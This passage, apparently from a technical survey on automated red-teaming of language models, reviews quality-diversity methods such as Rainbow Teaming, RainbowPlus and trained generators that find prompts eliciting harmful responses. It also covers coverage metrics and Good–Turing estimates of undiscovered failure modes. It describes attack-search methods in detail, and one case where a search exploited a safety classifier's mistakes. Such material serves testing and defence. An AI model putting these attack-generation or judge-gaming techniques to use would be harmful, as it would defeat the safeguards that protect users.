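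There is some reason to expect adapted tests to do better. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions in each cell than a separate search of that cell did. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that the best solutions in different cells probably have a lot in common. If the same idea works in 50 cells, the search will fill them quickly, but it may have found only one failure mode.

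Mouret and Clune also say that their method is unnecessary when a designer can directly ask for a design with given features, because working through every cell would then be enough. A robot designer can't ask for a blueprint with a given height, weight and energy use, because those features emerge only after building or simulating the robot. But a tester whose generator is a language model can ask it to write a polite request for a bakery. The generator may not comply exactly, and the model being tested may pass most of the tests, but a search of this kind should at least be compared with asking for fresh tests in each cell.

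### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first to use quality-diversity search to find failures in language models. Its main grid crossed ten risk categories with ten styles, giving 100 cells. Its modified version of MAP-Elites chooses the new test's cell in advance, favouring cells with low scores, and a language model rewrites a stored test to fit that cell. A filter discards rewrites that are too close to the original wording. The judge then compares the target's responses to the new test and the stored one, and the search keeps whichever test drew the more harmful response.

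After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the stored tests to be failures on two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, the figure was 98%. These percentages cannot be compared with the failure rates of ordinary searches, because they count only the winning attempt in each cell.

Each iteration handled a batch of 16 or 32 tests (the paper gives both numbers), so a run produced 32,000–64,000 candidates. The filter discarded about 24% of them, leaving roughly 240–490 tests per cell. That is around the 299 needed to detect a 1% failure rate, so enumeration could have covered the whole grid fairly thoroughly on a similar budget.

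To test whether the archive itself helped, Samvelyan and colleagues compared the full method with two baselines. One wrote a fresh test each time and ignored the archive, which is close to enumeration. The other altered stored tests but kept each new version in its parent's cell, so no cell could seed another. The full method beat both on Llama 2 7B. This is good evidence that seeding one cell from another helps, although it comes from one small model.

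A harmless version of the task shows the size of the gain more clearly. The grid sorted trivia questions by topic, question word and length, and the search looked for questions that Llama 2 7B got wrong and the 70B version got right. For example, when asked for the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*, the smaller model answered "USS Enterprise". A question that didn't expose an error could still enter an empty cell with a score of 0.1, as a starting point for better ones. The full method filled 97% of the cells, with a mean score of 0.91. Writing fresh questions without seeding filled 90%, with a mean of 0.79, and left gaps mainly among short questions.

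The filter made the tests much more varied. Without it, the share of failures in the archive rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of overlap in the tests' wording, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search was reusing successful tests in many cells with only small changes. A full grid can therefore hide the same repetition that affects other adaptive searches. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that these near-copies reveal a weakness shared across categories, but a tester who counts cells would count that weakness many times.

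The researchers also tried replacing the judge's comparisons with a score from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The resulting archive did better when rated by Llama Guard but worse when rated by GPT-4, which suggests that the search exploited the classifier's mistakes. Many tests also reached the maximum score, so no later test could replace them. Comparisons don't have this ceiling, but people still need to check the results. On a separate cybersecurity grid, the automated judges decided that every stored test had caused a failure, while a human expert agreed on only 80–94% of them, depending on the target.

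An archive also goes out of date quickly. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to refuse the tests in 12 archives, and its failure rate on tests from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the newly stored tests made it fail, so a developer who reran only the old tests would have wrongly thought the problem was almost solved.

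### Keeping several tests per cell

With one test per cell, the archive can't hold two unrelated weaknesses that share a category and a style. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) instead keeps every test that scores above 0.6. Its judge scores each test separately, because comparing every new test with all the stored ones would take more and more computation as the cells fill up.

On Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus stored an average of 10,418 tests after 1,000 iterations, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. This difference means little, because Rainbow Teaming keeps one test in each of its grid's 100 cells and so can't store more than 100. RainbowPlus also wrote 20 candidates per iteration, while Rainbow Teaming wrote only one.

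Dang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by taking only the highest-scoring RainbowPlus test from each cell. With one set of starting prompts, 95.55% of these tests made Ministral fail, compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming. But the two methods still differed in the number of candidates. The Rainbow Teaming baseline had about ten per cell, whereas the original Rainbow Teaming experiments used hundreds and a much larger generator. This probably explains much of the baseline's poor results, including failure rates of only 3–14% on Gemma 2 9B.

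In a smaller experiment on Llama 2 7B, the archive grew roughly in proportion to the number of candidate tests written. Over 50 iterations, writing one candidate per iteration led to 14 stored tests, ten led to 120, and 30 led to 429. The share of candidates stored hardly changed, at 28%, 24% and 29%.

The reported failure rate also depends on the minimum score for storing a test. The last column below multiplies the two before it.

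| Minimum score | Stored tests | Share that are failures | Approximate number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 210 | 66.2% | 139 |
| 0.4 | 159 | 81.3% | 129 |
| 0.6 | 133 | 89.0% | 118 |
| 0.8 | 102 | 93.9% | 96 |

The strictest setting has the best failure rate but produces the fewest failures. A developer who wants examples for repairing a model might prefer the loosest setting, even though it looks worst by the usual measure.

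It is also unclear how varied the additional tests are. Dang and colleagues report a diversity score of about 0.84 for both methods on Ministral, but they calculated the RainbowPlus score from the version with one test per cell because comparing all the tests would have taken too much computation. The 10,418 tests might expose many weaknesses per cell or only a few, reworded many times. Storing more tests makes it possible to find out, but only if someone groups them by cause.

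### Training generators to fill the grid

Rainbow Teaming labels each test before writing it, so a test goes into the cell for the requested style even if the generator ignores that style. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) has judges classify each test after it is written. It also uses the archive to train four generators, which can then write new tests on request.

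Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells. In training, a generator receives a cell and writes a test for it. Its reward is

R = r × p_c × p_s,

where r is the judged probability that the response is unsafe, p_c the probability that it falls in the requested risk category, and p_s the probability that the test has the requested style. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the reward is 0.36. A harmful response in the wrong category earns little, so the generator can't collect high rewards everywhere by repeating one success. Every 400 steps, the system also reassigns the styles, giving each generator those it produces most often.

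The underlying training method is GFlowNet, which is meant to sample tests in proportion to their scores. The table shows the share of cells with at least one test, whether or not that test was a failure.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original starting prompts | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Generator fine-tuned on examples labelled by cell | 75% | 83% | 82% |
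| Full method | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The fourth row shows that before any reinforcement learning, a generator trained only on labelled examples to write for a requested cell matched or beat GFlowNet. The rest of the method added a useful 15–21 percentage points, but most of the breadth came from telling the generator which cell to write for.

The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is less fair. Wang and colleagues started Rainbow Teaming from the original prompts, while their generators learned from a larger set that another search method had already improved. Rainbow Teaming may also have lost cells because its tests didn't have the requested style, which was not checked in the original experiments.

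A covered cell does not necessarily contain a failure. Wang and colleagues also report the sum of the best scores in all cells. For Llama it is 102.2, an average of 0.69 across the roughly 148 covered cells. The average for Gemma is 0.62. These are much better than Rainbow Teaming's averages of about 0.52 on both models, but some cells probably contain only tests that the target passes.

The judge that labels styles also shapes the training, so the generators might have learned to produce outputs that score well only with that judge. Wang and colleagues checked this by having a different model relabel the styles. The total scores fell by 2–10%, but their method still scored well above GFlowNet and ordinary reinforcement learning. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on one judge's style labels, although the harm scores still came from the original classifier.

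### When the grid is small enough to enumerate

A quality-diversity search can build new tests from labelled parts instead of starting with text. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, evolves combinations of these parts, and templates then turn each combination into a prompt. The grid has six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of length, or 216 cells. Each failure is labelled with the combination that caused it, which makes the results easy for a developer to read.

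The search ran 900 tests against most targets, 30 in each of 30 generations. It filled only 36 cells, and progress levelled off after about 20 generations. Without a comparison with another search, it is impossible to say whether evolution helped. It may not have been needed, because strategy and encoding form only 36 combinations and the tester can select any of them directly. The same 900 tests could have covered every combination 25 times, giving a failure rate for each. Mouret and Clune recommend working through the grid in a case very close to this one.

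On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, every stored test scored 0.4, the score for an ambiguous response. Since no test scored higher than another, the search could fill empty cells but could not improve the full ones. Mitra suggests that the model's soft refusals provide no useful signal for an evolutionary search. The judge is at least as plausible an explanation. It looked for refusal phrases, used only a few possible scores, and got about 12% of a sample of 50 responses wrong. A judge with a finer scale might have found differences among the ambiguous responses.

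### Limits of the chosen dimensions

In all these methods, people choose the dimensions of the grid before the search begins. The navigation grid above covers venue and style, but the assistant might also fail when a driver changes their mind halfway through a request. The search may find an example of this by chance, but nothing directs it to find more. If it finds two in the same cell, it keeps only one. The tester also can't discover the gap by checking for empty cells, because the grid has no cell for changes of mind.

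Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed features as a limitation and suggest discovering features automatically. Dang and colleagues make the same point about their own grid. Wang and colleagues expect a different list of styles to change their scores, and leave measuring the change to future work. Quality-diversity search is therefore best understood as an efficient way to work through a category list. It spreads tests across the list's dimensions, and any other variety is accidental.

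### Grouping tests without a grid

One possible remedy is to form groups from the tests themselves. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) describes a search that groups tests with similar text into "species" and uses these to choose which tests to alter and combine. Once a species stops improving, the search no longer picks tests from it to alter or combine, which is meant to keep one successful species from taking over.

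They compared two measures of similarity, one that uses embeddings and one that asks a language model whether each text implies the other. They combined each measure with two grouping rules. The leader rule compares a new test with the highest-scoring member of each group. The chain rule lets a test join a group if it is close enough to any established member. The chain rule can group very different tests together. A request for a restaurant may be close to a request for a hotel restaurant, which is close to a request for a hotel, so all three end up in the same group.

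This happened on a large scale when Shelar and Desell grouped 3,139 tests from earlier runs. With the implication measure, the chain rule put 96% of grouped tests into one group, and about 81% of grouped tests were off topic for their group. With embeddings, the largest group held 14%, and fewer than 2% were off topic.

They then ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 tests per run, along with a search without groups. Llama 3.1 8B was both the generator and the target. The table gives medians over the ten runs.

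| Similarity measure | Grouping rule | Number of groups | Average score of the top 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chain | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Chain | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | None | – | 0.60 |

The chain rule did better, but the runs varied so much that chance could explain the difference. The 95% interval for its advantage is −0.113 to 0.215 with embeddings and −0.004 to 0.315 with implication. The number of groups is also a poor predictor of the score, since the search with two groups scored as well as the one with 55. In all five set-ups, the top 50 tests became less varied as the search went on, despite the grouping.

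Embeddings with the chain rule gave the most encouraging result. They produced 21 groups whose best test scored at least 0.9, covering 20 topics. The implication measure with the same rule left 70 ungrouped tests in that range, and 34 of them belonged to the topic of a single starting prompt. Embeddings apparently helped preserve several topics. But the topic labels come from the 50 prompts that started every run, so this result shows how many of the original topics survived. It is little evidence of whether the search can find a kind of failure that the starting prompts didn't include.

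These results don't support dropping the grid. Shelar and Desell did not run MAP-Elites or Rainbow Teaming for comparison, and they tested only one small target. Their experiment also shows that the tester's assumptions still matter without a category list, because changing the similarity measure reduced the number of groups from 55 to two. A grid also has the practical advantage that its empty cells show the tester what the search has not reached, whereas a group exists only once the search has found a test to put in it.

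## What coverage figures show and how to estimate undiscovered failures

A filled cell in a grid is harder to interpret than an empty one. It may hold a test that the target passed, a failure, or a failure that the developer has since repaired. A figure like "90% coverage" could refer to any of these.

### Tested, failed and repaired cells

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, define a separate measure for each. They studied process reward models, which score every step of another model's reasoning. Developers use the scores to train models and to choose between answers. A failure here is an edit that makes a correct solution wrong but raises its score, and its severity is the size of the increase, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search used MAP-Elites on a grid of five kinds of edit in five sizes, or 25 cells. The three measures are:

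- Visitation coverage, the share of cells in which the search has scored at least one test.
- Exploit coverage, the share in which it has found a failure.
- Robustness coverage, the share for which the tester has established an upper limit on the severity of any failure that remains after repair.

Visitation coverage is a rough measure of testing effort, because a cell counts as covered after one test. In the ten-category example, enumeration and the adaptive search both reach 100% coverage, although the adaptive search runs only ten tests in each of nine categories.

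Exploit coverage depends on both the search and the target, so a high figure can mean a thorough search or a weak model. It also doesn't measure how severe the failures are. On the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search found failures in 10 of the 25 cells, and the largest raised the score by 0.294. On a second model, from the RLHFlow project, it found failures in all 25 cells, but none raised the score by more than 0.005.

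Setting a minimum severity helps separate minor failures from larger ones. The search found some failure on 16.8% of the problems it tried with the Qwen model, but only 3.7% had one that raised the score by more than 0.1. Zero coverage can also be misleading. Every result for a third model was exactly zero because the testing software had failed to read the model's scores, so Shihab and Afrin discarded those results.

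Exploit coverage is at least useful for comparing searches of the same target. With 45 tests per problem, random edits and enumeration each found failures in 48% of the Qwen model's cells, MAP-Elites in 40%, and a search for the single worst failure in 12%. Enumerating only 25 cells takes few tests, so this is another grid that did not need an adaptive search.

Robustness coverage is the hardest to establish. Training on one failure from a cell does not necessarily repair the cell, because other failures in it may survive. Shihab and Afrin propose running a new search from fresh starting points after the repair, and counting a cell as repaired only if the search finds no failure in it above a stated severity. This result is evidence of repair but not proof, because the new search can miss failures too.

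### Average severity and worst severity

Suppose the tester does have valid upper limits for a share ρ of the cells, and no failure in them exceeds severity ε. Let U be the worst severity in the other cells before the repair, and s the most that retraining could have added to it. If each cell's severity is that of its worst failure, then

average severity ≤ ρ × ε + (1 − ρ) × (U + s).

The proof only adds up the limits for the two groups of cells. If a developer repairs eight of ten cells to at most 0.05, and the other two started at 0.9 and got at most 0.05 worse, the average is at most 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23. A tester who knows nothing about the unrepaired cells has to assume the maximum of 1 for them, which gives 0.24. Shihab and Afrin also give a version that weights each cell by its share of real use, which is better when users reach some cells far more often than others.

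No such formula exists for the worst remaining failure. Suppose the worst failure in each of 100 grid cells has severity 0.9, and the developer repairs 99 of the cells perfectly. The average across cells falls to 0.009, but the worst remaining severity is still 0.9. A repaired share below 100% therefore cannot, on its own, guarantee any reduction in the worst case.

Shihab and Afrin ran a simulation to show how large the gap can be. They made a 24 × 24 grid (576 cells) with known severities. A few regions were severe and most cells were mild. After a set number of tests, the simulation reduced the severity of every cell that MAP-Elites had reached to 0.0167. The last column below shows what the worst severity would be if it fell in proportion to coverage.

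| Tests | Cells repaired | Worst remaining severity | If it fell in line with coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Between 500 and 1,000 tests, the search reached about 155 more cells, but the worst remaining severity did not change. At 96% coverage, the average severity was at most 0.04, while the worst cell was still at 0.62. The simulation used invented severities and assumed perfect repairs, so it checks the arithmetic but is not evidence about real models. A different arrangement of severe cells would give a different curve.

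Shihab and Afrin also tested a real repair, with broadly similar results. They trained the Qwen model on 20 failures from half of their problems and searched again on the other half. The number of problems with a failure fell from 8 out of 54 to between 2 and 4, depending on the run. The largest score increase fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so the worst failure was still more than half as severe as before. Failures found by random edits or enumeration worked at least as well for training as those found by MAP-Elites.

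### Adding a distance

To limit the worst case, the tester also needs to know how far an untested input can be from a tested one. Let r be the largest distance from any possible failure to the nearest input the tester has checked, and let L be the fastest rate at which severity can change with distance. If every checked input has a severity of at most ε after the repair, then

worst remaining severity ≤ ε + L × r.

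This follows because every possible failure lies within a distance r of a checked input, and severity can rise by at most L × r over that distance.

Shihab and Afrin put their Qwen results into the formula, using ε = 0.02 and L = 0.46, the fastest change they had observed. They set the distance between two different kinds of edit to at least 1. Whether they checked the top 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells, r stayed at 1 and the limit at 0.48. r fell to 0 and the limit to 0.02 only when they checked all 25 cells. Extra checks lower the limit only if they reach the parts of the grid that are far from everything checked so far.

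They say that these numbers are not a guarantee. The true L may be higher than any change they observed, and r measures distances between cells, even though two edits in the same cell can be very different texts. The problem seems worse for language models in general, because adding the word "not" can reverse a request's meaning while barely changing the request by most measures of distance. L could then be so large that the limit is useless. The theorem is probably most useful for showing what a tester would have to measure before making any claim about the worst case.

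### Coverage inside the model

All these figures depend on how people label the tests. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, measure coverage from the target's internal activity instead. They first run about 100 harmful prompts, called the calibration set, and record the activations in the model's middle layers, which are long lists of numbers. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions in which these activations vary most. For a new test x with activations h(x), the score on direction j is

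f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ),

where v_j is the direction and μ is the average over the calibration set.

RACC computes six coverage figures from the scores. Three measure the directions separately: the share that at least one test activates strongly, the share that rank among at least one test's top two, and the share of intensity levels that the tests reach. The other three measure combinations by counting the pairs of directions that are active together, the clusters of similar activations that the tests fall into, and the clusters with at least one test far from their centre.

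The older alternative is neuron coverage, which counts activity across the whole network, whether or not it relates to safety. To compare the two, Wei, Zhang and colleagues added different kinds of prompts to a base set of harmful prompts and measured the change in coverage. The figures are averages over three models with about 7 billion parameters each, on two benchmarks.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron coverage, SorryBench | Neuron coverage, ORBench |
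|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +11.0% | +8.8% | +7.9% |
| Rewordings of prompts in the set | +1.7% | +6.7% | +7.8% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +2.7% | +21.6% | +43.3% |
| Successful attacks | +7.7% | +17.9% | +9.6% | +12.9% |

Adding harmless prompts raised neuron coverage the most, which makes neuron coverage a poor guide for safety testing. RACC barely rose with harmless prompts. It rose only slightly with reworded prompts on SorryBench, though rather more on ORBench. RACC also increased with the breadth of the test set. It was 52% higher for 100 prompts from ten categories of harm than for 100 prompts from two, while neuron coverage hardly changed.

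RACC was less reliable at giving successful attacks higher coverage than ordinary harmful prompts. On the Vicuna model, successful attacks raised coverage on SorryBench by 7.63%, while ordinary harmful prompts raised it by 7.62%. On Qwen, the base set already activated at least 99% of the directions, so that coverage figure could barely rise.

The method needs access to the model's activations, which usually limits it to developers and people who test open-weight models. Its calibration set is also, in effect, a list of categories. When Wei, Zhang and colleagues calibrated RACC on two categories of harm, coverage was 25% lower with prompts from two other categories than with prompts from the same two. They reasonably take this as evidence that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated for. But a tester who leaves a kind of harm out of the calibration set can get a high score without properly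 testing for that harm.

### The chance of finding something new

Coverage compares a search with a list. A tester can also use the search's own results to estimate what remains undiscovered, with a method developed by Alan Turing and I.J. Good. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma machine. Ecologists later used such methods to estimate how many species they had missed in a rainforest, and Böhme brought them to software testing in 2018. He reasoned that the rare species in a sample are the best evidence about the missing ones, which must be even rarer.

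Each failure mode in AI testing is the counterpart of a species in an ecological survey. The tester needs to estimate the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next test reveals a mode not seen before. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass, as in *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026).

Suppose the tester has run n independent tests. Take one of them out and ask whether it would have been a discovery if the other n − 1 had come first. It would have been only if its failure mode appears nowhere else in the results. The share of tests that pass this check is the number of modes seen exactly once, f_1, divided by n. This gives the Good–Turing estimate, which Good-UCB applies to each option separately:

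discovery probability ≈ f_1 / n.

The algebra confirms it. If mode i occurs in a share p_i of tests, all n tests miss it with probability (1 − p_i)^n, so the expected discovery probability is

Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n.

The expected number of modes seen exactly once is Σ n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1), which is the expected total probability of the modes still unseen after n − 1 tests. On average, the estimate is therefore slightly too high for a search of n tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts the average excess at no more than 1/n.

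Suppose a search runs 500 independent tests and finds 60 failures in 12 modes. Five modes appeared once, three appeared twice, and the other four account for the remaining 49 failures. The estimate is 5 / 500, or 1%, so the tester can expect to run about 100 more tests before finding a new mode. Passing tests count as one more class, which the tester has seen hundreds of times, so they add nothing to f_1.

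An estimate from five observations is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n).

For 500 tests and 95% confidence, this error bound is 0.23, so the guarantee is only that the discovery probability is below about 24%. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take around 257,000 tests. The actual error is usually much smaller than this worst case. If the count of five behaves like other counts of rare events, a reasonable 95% range for the discovery probability is 0.3% to 2.3%.

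If no mode appeared exactly once, the formula gives zero, which is too optimistic after any finite search. A simple precaution is to use f_1 = 1 instead.

### How many modes are missing?

A discovery probability of 1% could come from one undiscovered mode that affects 1% of tests, or from a hundred that each affect 0.01%. An estimator by the statistician Anne Chao gives a minimum for the number. In the form that Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, use, the number of undiscovered modes is about

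((n − 1) / n) × f_1² / (2 f_2),

where f_2 is the number of modes seen exactly twice. In the example this is 0.998 × 25 / 6, or 4.2, which makes about 16 modes in total.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes Chao's estimate as a lower bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected number of undiscovered modes is at least as large as Chao's expression when f_1 and f_2 take their expected values. The two are equal only if all modes are equally likely, which failure modes never are, so the true total is probably above 16. The formula gives no upper limit.

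The tester can also predict what a longer search would find. The Good–Toulmin estimate for a search extended by a fraction t of its length is

f_1 × t − f_2 × t² + f_3 × t³ − …

For 250 more tests, t is 0.5. If the four common modes each appeared at least ten times, their terms are negligible and the prediction is 2.5 − 0.75, or about 1.8 new modes. When t is above 1, the formula becomes unstable because the later terms grow instead of shrinking, so it is unsuitable for predicting a search more than twice as long as the original.

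All these estimates, like the number of modes found, depend on how the tester groups the failures. The table shows the same 60 failures grouped in different ways.

| Grouping | Modes found | Seen once | Seen twice | Discovery probability | Chao's estimate of all modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures merged into one mode | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| Four single modes merged into two pairs | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.2% | 10 |
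| Original | 12 | 5 | 3 | 1.0% | 16 |
| One pair split into two single modes | 13 | 7 | 2 | 1.4% | 25 |
| All three pairs split | 15 | 11 | 0 | 2.2% | 70 |
| Every failure a separate mode | 60 | 60 | 0 | 12.0% | 1,826 |

When f_2 is zero, the table uses Liyanage and colleagues' substitute, ((n − 1) / n) × f_1 × (f_1 − 1) / 2. With the finest grouping, the discovery probability equals the failure rate.

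Two careful people might well disagree about whether to split three pairs of failures into separate modes, but doing so doubles the discovery probability and more than quadruples Chao's total. Because the discovery probability changes less, it is safer to publish, preferably for two or three reasonable groupings. Readers also need to know the grouping procedure, because a developer can lower the figure by merging modes.

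### When the search adapts

The estimates assume that every test comes from the same distribution, independently of the others. An adaptive search breaks this assumption on purpose.

Software testers have studied the problem in greybox fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A greybox fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and makes later inputs by altering the ones it has kept. These stored inputs, called seeds, work much like the stored tests in a MAP-Elites archive. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for independent tests "systematically and substantially" understate the risk in such a search. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need to search orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

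They call the cause adaptive bias: the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. Suppose a failure mode has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each of the first 490 tests. The search then finds a useful seed, and the chance rises to 1% for the last ten. The average over the 500 tests is

(490 × 0.00001 + 10 × 0.01) / 500 = 0.02%,

but the chance in the next test is 1%, almost fifty times as high. An estimator that treats all 500 results alike reflects the average.

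Collapse causes a different problem. A collapsed generator keeps rewriting tests that worked, so it soon finds each of its failure modes many times and f_1 falls to zero. The resulting low estimate may be accurate for that generator's next test, which is unlikely to find anything new. But it doesn't measure how many failures remain in the target, because a different generator might find dozens more.

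Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz introduced two kinds of correction. The Reset estimator counts only what the search has seen exactly once since it added its most recent seeds, and still divides by the total number of tests. The Mean Local estimator makes a separate Good–Turing estimate for each seed and weights it by the chance that the search will choose that seed next.

Suppose an AI tester's archive has two stored tests. The search has altered the first test 200 times and found two modes exactly once each, which gives an estimate of 2 / 200, or 1%. It added the second test recently, has altered it 20 times, and has found three modes exactly once each, which gives 3 / 20, or 15%. If the search picks the first test 80% of the time and the second 20%, the Mean Local estimate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 15% = 3.8%. Pooling the results would give 5 / 220, or 2.3%, because 200 of the 220 alterations were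 made to the first test.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, address a separate source of error that arises when one test reveals several new things at once. In one of their examples, the hundredth run of a program enters code that no earlier run had reached. The number of code blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good–Turing formula gives 1,021 / 100 = 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Their estimator instead counts the runs that contain at least one such block. There are three, so the estimate is 3 / 100, or 3%.

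The same correction makes sense for AI agents, because one long task can go wrong in several ways. If three of the five failure modes seen only once in the earlier example came from the same agent run, only three runs would contain such a mode, and the discovery probability would be 0.6% instead of 1%.

On eight real programs tested without adaptation, the new estimator's median error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. For the database program SQLite, the true discovery probability fell to 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. The new estimator's estimate fell to that level after 7.2 minutes, and Good–Turing's after 356 minutes.

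The results were much worse when the fuzzer adapted. Lee and Böhme combined their method with the Mean Local estimator and compared the combination with the two older corrections on the same programs.

| Estimator | Typical error across the eight programs |
|---|---|
| Reset | At least 100 times too low on every program |
| Mean Local | About 13 to 740 times too high |
| Mean Local, dependency-aware | About 2 to 680 times too high |

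Overestimating is safer than underestimating, because it leads to extra testing rather than false confidence. But an estimate that may be hundreds of times too high is little help in deciding when to stop. The estimate is too high partly because the search keeps adding seeds it has not used yet, and the method has to assign each one a high default value.

Liyanage and colleagues divide the record of an adaptive search into stretches short enough that the search changes little within each one. They shuffle the tests within each stretch so that it resembles a search that does not adapt, which lets them use the usual estimators. They then fit a line through the estimates to predict how quickly the search will reach new code. In week-long tests of five programs, this reduced the prediction error at least tenfold on four.

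Running the search longer may also help, since Böhme found in 2018 that the estimates for an adaptive fuzzer became more accurate as the search went on. Some researchers have since suggested trusting the estimates once the number of things seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, set out a plan to test this rule, partly on artificial programs whose reachable code they know in advance. They point out that adaptive bias might level off or grow again instead of shrinking steadily. The rule looks risky for an AI search because a collapsed generator can meet it by repeating itself.

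All of this evidence comes from programs that run thousands of times a minute and from code that software can count automatically. An AI search is far shorter, and somebody has to decide which failures to group together. A more dependable option is to keep testing and count how often something new turns up, which is how Lee and Böhme measured the true discovery probability. After an adaptive search, the tester can run 500 more tests from a fixed generator that ignores the earlier results. If five of them fail in ways not yet on the list, the discovery probability for that generator is about 1%, however biased the first search was.

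### From failure rates to real use

The same bias affects the failure rate, which normally rises as an adaptive search improves, even though the target stays the same. The failure rate is therefore a poor guide to prevalence, the share of real requests that lead to a failure. In the ten-category example with evenly spread requests, the failure rate was 27.5% and the prevalence was 4.8%.

Weighting each category's failure rate by its share of real use, w_i, corrects for running more tests in some categories than in others:

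prevalence ≈ w_1 × f_1 / n_1 + w_2 × f_2 / n_2 + … + w_k × f_k / n_k.

Here f_i and n_i are again the failures and tests in category i, not the mode counts of the Good–Turing formulas.

The result can still be very uncertain. In the earlier case, A and B each receive 1% of requests, the other eight categories each receive 12.25%, and the true prevalence is about 1.4%. If all 80 of the adaptive search's tests in those eight categories pass, the estimate is about 0.4%, all of it from A and B. One failure among the 80 adds 12.25% × 1/10, or 1.2 percentage points, and raises the estimate to 1.6%. With enumeration's 100 tests per category, one failure in one of these categories adds only 0.12 points.

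It is therefore useful to report how much real use falls in thinly tested categories. *Blind-Spot Mass* extends the Good–Turing idea from situations a system has never met to those with too few examples to rely on. In the case above, visitation coverage is 100% because every category has some tests, but 99% of requests fall in categories with only ten tests each.

An adaptive search can underestimate a category's failure rate if it stops testing after a low early result and never goes back to check it. Weighting does not correct this. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% and the rule runs one test, then moves on if it passes or runs nine more if it fails. Nine times out of ten, the recorded rate is 0%. Otherwise, it averages (1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 19%. The average over many searches is therefore 0.1 × 19%, or 1.9%, far below the true rate. Bandit rules like the one in CART can have a milder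 form of the same problem. The tester can avoid it by calculating prevalence only from tests whose number was fixed in advance, such as an equal first round in every category.

A more serious error occurs when the search selects tests within a category because they make the target fail. Suppose 5% of requests ask for medical advice and the target fails 1% of them, so the category contributes 0.05 percentage points to the prevalence. After adapting, the generator writes medical questions that the target fails 40% of the time. The weighted formula then gives 5% × 40%, or 2 percentage points, which is forty times the true contribution. The estimate is wrong even though the category's weight is correct, because the generator's questions no longer resemble those that users ask.

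Ecologists face a similar problem when they find a rare species and then search the surrounding area more closely. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes their solution, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and recommends developing a similar one for adaptive software tests. The estimator weights each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of entering the sample. In an AI search, if the generator was ten times as likely as a user to write a particular test, that test would count as a tenth of a test.

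To apply this method, the tester needs the probability of each test under both the generator and real use. Some generators can supply the first probability, but estimating the second requires a good model of what users write. If the generator never writes the plain questions that make up most real traffic, weighting also cannot correct for their absence. To estimate prevalence, the tester is better off drawing a separate sample of real requests within each category and keeping the adaptive search's failures as examples to repair.

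## Failures outside the category list

A fresh sample of real requests corrects the bias of an adaptive search, but a tester can still overlook a failure in that sample. A search can miss a failure mode completely because the category list omits it, the search never reaches it from its starting tests, or the judge doesn't recognise it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that most safety benchmarks test risk types chosen in advance, with predetermined triggers, and that only two address entirely unforeseen behaviour.

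### What a bigger budget can fix

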